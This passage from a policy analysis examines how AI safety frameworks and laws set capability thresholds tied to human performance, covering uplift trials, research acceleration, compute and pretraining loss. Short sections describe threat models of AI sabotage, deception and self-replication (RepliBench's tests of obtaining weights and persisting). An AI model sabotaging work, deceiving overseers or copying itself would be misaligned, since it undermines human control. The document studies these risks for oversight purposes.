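| None | The AI Act; OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold; Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems |

### People who receive help

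Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar threshold for models that give novices meaningful help beyond what 2021 tools could offer.

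These rules apply based on how much better people do with the model, even if the model doesn't match anyone's abilities. That improvement depends on which skills people already have. Suppose a person must complete all three stages of a project to succeed.

| Chance of passing | Planning | Laboratory work | Troubleshooting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Eli | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |

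Suppose a model raises anyone's chance at the planning stage to 90 per cent but is no use in the laboratory. Dee's chance of success stays at 8.1 per cent, while Eli's rises to 72.9 per cent. On average, the model makes success five times as likely. But if Dee and Eli divided up the stages, they would have a 72.9 per cent chance with or without the model.

The same model can be very helpful or useless, depending on who uses it and whether they have a partner. Anthropic's wording covers "individuals or groups", which suggests that helping Eli is enough. A trial with many novices could measure both the average gain and the share of people who gain a lot. It is still possible to decide whether a model meets the threshold when abilities are uneven, but the trial needs more people, and the rule should specify which of the two results counts.

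In 2025, Anthropic specified that it would compare what attackers could do using full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. It acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison was hard to make in practice. Version 3.4 keeps the description of the recipients but drops these conditions from the threshold.

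Evidence of whether a model has reached a trigger has been a bigger problem than the trigger's wording. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The best models' time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow roughly tenfold during a year-long trial.

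Both companies have dealt with this by acting before they were sure. Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without establishing that a model had passed the threshold. OpenAI did the same two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This is sensible when the safeguards are not too burdensome. But Anthropic found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

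### Replacing a scarce expert

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains most of these terms in footnotes. "A small number" means hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm would have to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

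The 2025 version compared whole teams. It covered models that could bring people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. This standard is a composite, since nobody on such a team can do everything the team can. The newer threshold requires the model to supply only the expertise that the team lacks. A model could qualify even if it were much worse than the specialist at writing grant applications or managing a laboratory, because the rest of the team can do those things.

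Specialists' own uneven abilities could still cause some confusion. If design and production need different experts, a team without AI would have to recruit two people, but the threshold mentions only one. A sensible reading is that a model that replaces two scarce experts meets the threshold, since it has also replaced one. But a company with a strong reason to avoid the threshold could read it more literally.

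Anthropic adopted the current wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its models, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route. The worry has some merit, because AI can do a task by a method that no person would use, as chess programs do. The explanation in Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by focusing on what the team can accomplish with the model. An evaluator who follows the explanation would count an unfamiliar method that someone looking only for a copy of the expert might miss.

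Measuring the threshold is harder than interpreting it. The reference group has only a few hundred members, and nobody can safely ask them to do the whole task as a human baseline. Evaluators therefore have to test harmless parts of the work and judge whether a model that does well on them could help with the rest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" for help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't define "expert-level", which could mean anything from the skill of a licensed practitioner to the combined skill of a team of specialists with complementary expertise.

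This matters less than it might, because whether the law covers a company depends on the computing power used to train its model and, for the heaviest duties, on the company's revenue. A developer can't escape the law by arguing that its model is worse than an expert. "Expert-level assistance" is part of the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which also requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The vague phrase does give developers some discretion over which weapons risks they assess.

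SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers an AI system that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This compares the system's conduct, not its ability, with a person's, so the person's skill doesn't matter.

### Replacing a workforce

Anthropic has revised its thresholds for AI research more often than any others. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own. In October 2024 it decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for stronger safeguards. It kept them as a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold in two, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one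 for "dramatic acceleration".

The 2025 policy also let Anthropic rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was easier to test than whether a model could do a whole job, but the span from two to eight hours is large. At the recent rate of progress, a model with an eight-hour time horizon arrives about seven months after one with a two-hour horizon.

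By February 2026 the shortcut was of little use, because models had become too good at the tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was much of what the threshold would have required.

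Later evidence persuaded METR (2026) that the risk was very low. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund explain that a single threshold replaced the earlier two and applies to a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By April the policy again had a condition about replacing people, as *Autonomy Threat Models* describes. In version 3.4, this condition is met when models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.

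This wording avoids the problem of choosing among entry-level researchers with different strengths, because the test is whether the work of Anthropic's entire research staff would still get done without them. It also sets a much higher standard. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe from the first section are the entire staff and divide the work according to their strengths. Together they score 70 in coding, 65 in writing, 55 in designing experiments and 60 in planning. The AI system in that example scored 75, 70, 50 and 35. It would fall short of Ben only in planning, but short of the three together in both planning and designing experiments.

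The "fully substitute" test therefore still depends almost entirely on the AI's weakest necessary skill. It is also a late warning, because research could speed up greatly while people still did a few essential tasks. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. By then the company was about to declare the overall threshold met on other grounds.

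The limit on cost answers Grace's old question of whether "human-level AI" must work for a human's wage, but it doesn't specify which costs to include. Suppose a company pays its researchers $1 billion a year and spends $4 billion on computing for their experiments. If only the workforce counts, an AI workforce that cost $8 billion and ran the same experiments would fail the test, because it would be eight times as expensive as the researchers. If the experiments count too, it would pass, because the totals would be $12 billion and $5 billion, a ratio of 2.4.

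Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 deals with this by requiring "all-inclusive costs" to be roughly comparable to those of people. But its threshold for automation is ambiguous in another way. It covers AI that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI", and "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. If Google had 20 such teams and AI could replace three of them, the threshold would be met on the first reading and far off on the second, however thoroughly the AI was tested.

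In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the lower threshold for AI self-improvement, "High", when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A researcher with brilliant ideas who programs badly would gain more from such an assistant than an excellent programmer would. The right measure is therefore the total effect across the staff, which OpenAI could estimate by giving some researchers a human assistant and others the model. This would be expensive, but much more informative than a list of engineers' skills.

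For the next level, "Critical", one of OpenAI's two conditions is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Scientists' uneven abilities matter here because the agent could be better than the median scientist at everything, better than the best scientist overall, or better at each part of the job than the best scientist at that part. These could be years apart. The other condition avoids this problem by measuring speed. It requires a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

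### People as the baseline for speed

Anthropic's threshold has a second condition, based on speed. The 2025 version compared progress with a fixed past rate. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, while better methods contributed another 2.8-fold yearly gain and improvements after training another threefold. Multiplying these gives the 35-fold yearly gain behind the 2025 definition. The estimate for improvements after training was informal, but the resulting standard was explicit and public.

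Version 3.4 has no fixed rate. Progress must be at least twice as fast as *both* the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. If E is the expected rate and F is the fastest past rate, progress must reach

2 × (the larger of E and F)

It must also be plausible that automation, rather than new staff or extra chips, accounts for a large part of the doubling, so that progress will probably speed up further if the trend continues.

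Suppose the fastest past rate was 15 points a year on some index of ability, and that progress would by now have slowed to 7 points a year without AI. The threshold is then 30 points a year. If AI tools kept progress at 15 points a year, they would have more than doubled the rate expected without them, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wrote this case into the July 2026 revision after discussion showed that the earlier wording did not settle it. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that AI speeds up development further.

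In an earlier revision, in April, Anthropic also clarified Version 3.0's phrase about compressing two years of progress into one. The phrase could have meant doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling how much researchers get done, and Anthropic specified the first. The difference can be large. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of researchers' output, for example, doubling the pace would take four times the output.

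Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", but not because human abilities are uneven. The threshold is based on a comparison with what a whole workforce achieved, so nobody has to choose a typical researcher or decide how much weight to give coding relative to planning.

The AI's uneven abilities are harder to avoid. Version 3.4 refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", which requires combining different abilities into one measure. Mowshowitz describes an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's overall index, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for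 internal work and gave it fewer general skills. An index that gave research skills more weight would have shown faster progress.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has an acceleration level, for AI whose use has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past. This avoids disputes over whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as substantial.

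### How Anthropic decided that its threshold was met

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not met the threshold for automated research. According to Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. The company believed AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

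METR had access to a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner explains that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

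A precise number removes the ambiguity from a trigger, but nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2, and nobody can measure the factor that precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The period METR used isn't quite the baseline in Anthropic's policy, but if the policy's ratio is about as uncertain, progress could be well past the threshold or still some way short of it.

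Readers outside the two organisations have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

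In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, in the document accompanying Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than by the performance of current ones.

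As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold before any existing model does. This helps when safeguards take a long time to build, because the results of faster research become visible only after the research is done. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

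Meeting the threshold also had lighter consequences than it would have had a year earlier. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to respond to dramatic acceleration with at least enough security to stop states from stealing a model's weights, and Anthropic expected to have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.4 recommends that the whole industry protect against the strongest attackers and make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone.

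Anthropic's own plans at the threshold include ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review of its published findings on these measures. It would have to delay its work if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, and if it also couldn't make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

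Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the threshold met because doing so had fewer consequences. That would fit the incentive problem Williams and Freund describe. But the timing doesn't prove it, since AI research had also sped up in the meantime.

Mowshowitz takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect a leading company to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. If a model were obviously risky in the way the rule was meant to capture, the company would probably act even if the model hadn't crossed the threshold. If so, the exact wording matters less than the judgment of the people applying it, and that judgment is weak protection if they ever have a strong reason to judge badly.

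Anthropic's policy also mentions, as a possible improvement, adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same duties. Such a threshold could be somewhat inaccurate without doing much harm, because crossing it too early would burden the company only slightly.

### Matching people in general

Uneven human abilities cause the most trouble for triggers that compare AI with people across a wide range of tasks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" partly by such a comparison. A system must match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". It must also be able to pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, and potentially to modify itself in ways that could evade human control.

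The bill doesn't specify which humans it means, and what counts as "most" domains depends on how one divides them. If a system beats people at coding, mathematics and writing but not at planning or teamwork, it is ahead in three domains out of five. If planning is split into scheduling, budgeting and setting priorities, the same system is ahead in only three out of seven. The definition also sets a low standard for superintelligence, since a system that only matched people in most domains would satisfy that part of it. As in California, however, the duty to submit a system for testing depends on computing power, so a developer couldn't avoid it by disputing the definition.

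The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave general parity much more weight. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Billions of dollars could therefore depend on how "most" was interpreted. If AI outperformed people in 40 per cent of jobs, and those jobs paid 60 per cent of all wages, it would meet the standard measured by wages but not by number of jobs.

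The two companies tried several ways to make the clause workable. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to define AGI as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profits, but a company could earn that much from a system with narrow abilities, or fail to earn it from a very general one with many competitors.

An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. After verification, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. A panel can settle a dispute even when a term is vague, much as a jury can decide whether someone acted reasonably. It also takes the decision away from a company that would profit from it. But unless the companies gave the panel a reference group, a list of tasks and a rule for combining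 the results, its members would have to choose their own, and a different panel might reach a different verdict.

In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Two well-advised parties with a great deal of money at stake thus replaced general parity with a date. A date works well for dividing revenue, but it would be a poor trigger for safeguards because nobody knows in advance when the danger will arrive.

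### Triggers that name no human level

Some current triggers make no comparison with human ability. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's Astra model met this threshold in September 2026. Evaluators must decide how many systems are "many" and which ones are well defended, but they don't need to know how well any human hacker would have done.

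Another example is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive, so that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Much of this depends on how people use the systems, which a test of ability alone would not measure.

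The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It applies stricter rules to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with other AI rather than with people, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. In practice, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computing power.

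These laws still allow thresholds that compare AI with humans. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a way of complying with the Act, define their own risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and to follow their own published frameworks. A company that writes "as good as an expert" into such a framework may therefore be legally bound by that loose wording.

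## Thresholds that do not rest on a general human level

Companies and legislators can set thresholds without comparing AI with people in general. They can measure how much a model helps its users, check whether it has the skills a harmful task needs, or track some property of the model or its training. Most of these thresholds still refer to people, but usually in a narrower role.

### Uplift trials

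In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and the rest to use only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment keeps the most skilled or determined participants from ending up mainly in one group. A rule can then take effect when the model improves results by a stated amount, such as doubling the success rate.

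In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, ran an eight-week laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that together resembled a more dangerous project. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of the time. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without the models. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

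Too few people finished for the trial to show whether the models doubled the completion rate. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

The choice of participants can matter as much as their number. Suppose a model triples everyone's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures).

| Participants | Success without the model | Success with it | Gain in points | Ratio |
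|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Trained students | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 |
| Specialists | 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 1.03 |

A rule that requires a doubling would apply only if the testers recruited novices, and one that requires a gain of 20 points would apply only if they recruited students. Neither rule would apply if they recruited specialists, although the model and its effect on the odds are the same in every row.

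The measured benefit of a model also depends on the task. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked participants for written plans instead of laboratory work, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without. Language models are better at improving a plan than at teaching manual skills, so a trial of planning alone can overstate how much a model helps with a whole project.

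In this design, people take part as the model's users. The threshold doesn't require a judgment about what a typical human can do, but someone still has to choose whose success counts. A trial for a rule about novices should recruit novices and report how much the gain varied between them, because an average can hide a few people who gained a great deal.

### Lists of required skills

An approach that takes less work is to list what a harmful task requires and test the model on each item. The model reaches the threshold when it, its tools and its user can between them meet every requirement of at least one method of doing the task.

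The UK's AI Security Institute built a test of this kind, RepliBench, in 2025. It divides an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing them on other computers and staying there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, so the institute concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

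An average would hide which groups of tasks the model failed. A model that passes 15 of 20 groups may be far from the full ability if the other five are indispensable, but very close if a human accomplice could easily do those tasks, such as passing an identity check.

Requiring every skill also makes the rule sensitive to testing errors. Suppose a model has all eight skills that a task needs, and each test detects its skill 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight tests are positive is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. If the rule requires only seven positive tests, the chance that it takes effect rises to about 81 per cent. A cautious drafter would therefore allow for one or two negative tests, although this would cause some false alarms.

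The list is harder to check. If a harm has rarely or never happened, there are few or no real cases to compare the list with, and it will tend to describe how people would do the task. The required skill levels are often based on human ability too, since the easiest way to find out how much skill a step needs is to watch specialists perform it. A threshold based on such a list still depends on people much less than a general human-level threshold does, because no one has to weigh one skill against another.

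### Measuring how much research speeds up

A rule aimed at the danger that AI will speed up its own development can be based on direct measurements of that speedup. The most rigorous evidence comes from experiments that randomly allow or forbid the use of AI on real work.

METR ran the best-known of these in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. A company that relied on its staff's impressions could therefore conclude that AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing it down.

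METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI is likely to help most on those tasks.

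Results also depend on what the programmers are trying to do. In an Anthropic experiment published in January 2026, 52 programmers worked with a software library new to them, some with AI and some without. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they scored 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without AI.

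Experiments like these need many more tasks to detect small effects than large ones. Suppose the natural logarithm of task times has a standard deviation of 1, so that one task often takes two or three times as long as another. A simple experiment then needs about 33 tasks with AI and 33 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of speed. To detect a 20 per cent speed-up, it needs about 470 of each. A small experiment therefore gives a reliable warning only once research has already become much faster.

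Even a large experiment produces results late, because staff have to adopt a tool and finish their work with it before anyone can analyse its effect, and the company keeps training new models in the meantime. This delay is a reason to let forecasts count, as Anthropic's trigger for a doubling of progress does. Faster programming also may not speed up research by the same amount if something else, such as a shortage of chips, is the bottleneck.

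Another approach is to look for faster improvement in the models themselves. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Models trained to reason step by step arrived at roughly the same time, so the cause was probably a new training method rather than AI doing the research.

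The same doubt applies to the more recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts that dates from 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist argues that if coding agents had caused the second change, as many people believe, one might expect the overall pace to have doubled twice, but instead each company sped up once. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The data are sparse, and other explanations fit them too. Still, a trigger that depends on AI having *caused* the acceleration needs more evidence than the acceleration itself.

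The human standard in this design is the pace of researchers working without AI. That pace is getting harder to observe, as METR found when programmers became reluctant to work without AI.

### A general floor with alarms for spikes

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the general floor of a model's abilities and the spikes above it. A rule based on their idea could require broad testing when the floor reaches a set level, and specific safeguards when a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, passes its own threshold.

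Someone has to choose the skills. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list:

- Mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, make a short and principled list, but may leave out skills that people lack.
- Practical skills, such as coding, are easier to connect with uses and harms, but one European catalogue contains about 14,000 of them.
- The tasks people already use AI for show its actual effects, but can't give early warning because the use has to come first.

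For an alarm about dangerous skills, the second list seems the most useful, provided that someone picks out the few entries that matter.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that a large change in their jaggedness index from one model to the next may be an early sign of danger. Here are three invented models, each tested on two skills, with z-scores limited to ±3.

| | Weaker skill | Stronger skill | Jaggedness index |
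|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Model 2 | +1 | +3 | 1 |
| Model 3 | +1 | +9, counted as +3 | 1 |

Between Models 1 and 2, the index falls by half because the floor rises, though the higher floor may make the model more dangerous. Between Models 2 and 3, the index doesn't change, although the stronger skill rises sharply. The index is therefore better suited to describing a model's profile, and an alarm for spikes has to use the unlimited score for each dangerous skill.

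This design openly keeps humans as the reference point, since Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". A company could instead replace the human average with the scores of an older model whose risks it understood. That would avoid the problem of uneven human abilities and show whether a new model performed differently, but not whether people could still keep up with it.

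Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data may even out a model's abilities, while reinforcement learning aimed at specific goals may make them more uneven. They haven't tested this. If they are right, measures of pretraining will track a model's weakest abilities better than its strongest ones.

### Training compute

The simplest threshold ignores abilities altogether and counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a typical language model, the number is roughly

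C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. Developers can work this out before training begins, so compute gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their cut-offs at 10²⁶.

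A fixed compute cut-off covers less each year as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Lowering the American cut-offs from 10²⁶ to the European 10²⁵ would therefore restore only about two years of coverage.

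On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that he said a cut-off of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

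The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and worries that unmonitored centres may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Both may be right, since monitoring could still detect the largest training runs but miss those for models that were at the frontier only months before.

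Thresholds based on training compute also miss the compute used after training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws around the world were based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when answering. A law that counts only training compute would treat a model the same whether it reasons for a second or an hour.

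These faults are less serious if compute only decides which developers have to assess their models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the cut-off, and a developer above it can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The assessment then involves comparing models with people again, through phrases such as SB 53's "expert-level assistance".

### Pretraining loss

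*Pretraining loss* measures what the compute achieved. After pretraining, testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. Perplexity is e^L, so the two measures contain the same information. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.

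In his essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

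Loss has several advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, it has no maximum score that models could reach soon, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects efficiency gains, which compute does not. OpenAI's loss figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes that Pachocki associates about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, going from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

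#### A limit relative to people

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published the company's call for limits "relative to people". Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

An IQ score places someone relative to other people, with the average set at 100. A loss of 0.76 places a model relative to other models, but it doesn't show how far the model is above or below any person.

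Human performance at predicting the next token in ordinary text wouldn't be a useful threshold. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on this task and found them consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, long before it could do most of what worries Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI could try to convert one scale to the other by finding the loss at which models usually match people on some set of tests. It would then have to choose the people, the tests and the rule for combining results, just as it would for a general human-level threshold. According to Constantin, the post makes the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a more useful human reference because it concerns one relationship between people and AI and can be tested directly. But the monitoring test would then determine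 whether a model had reached the threshold, and loss would only indicate when to run the test.

#### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Any such conversion also has to be stable, and the evidence suggests that it isn't. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own losses and gave three objections to using loss as a limit. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets out the figures behind his objections. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

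| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

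*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, not the most. This makes loss a poor basis for a safety limit. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a company that wants to show its model is safe needs evidence that the model is not capable, and a high loss doesn't provide it.

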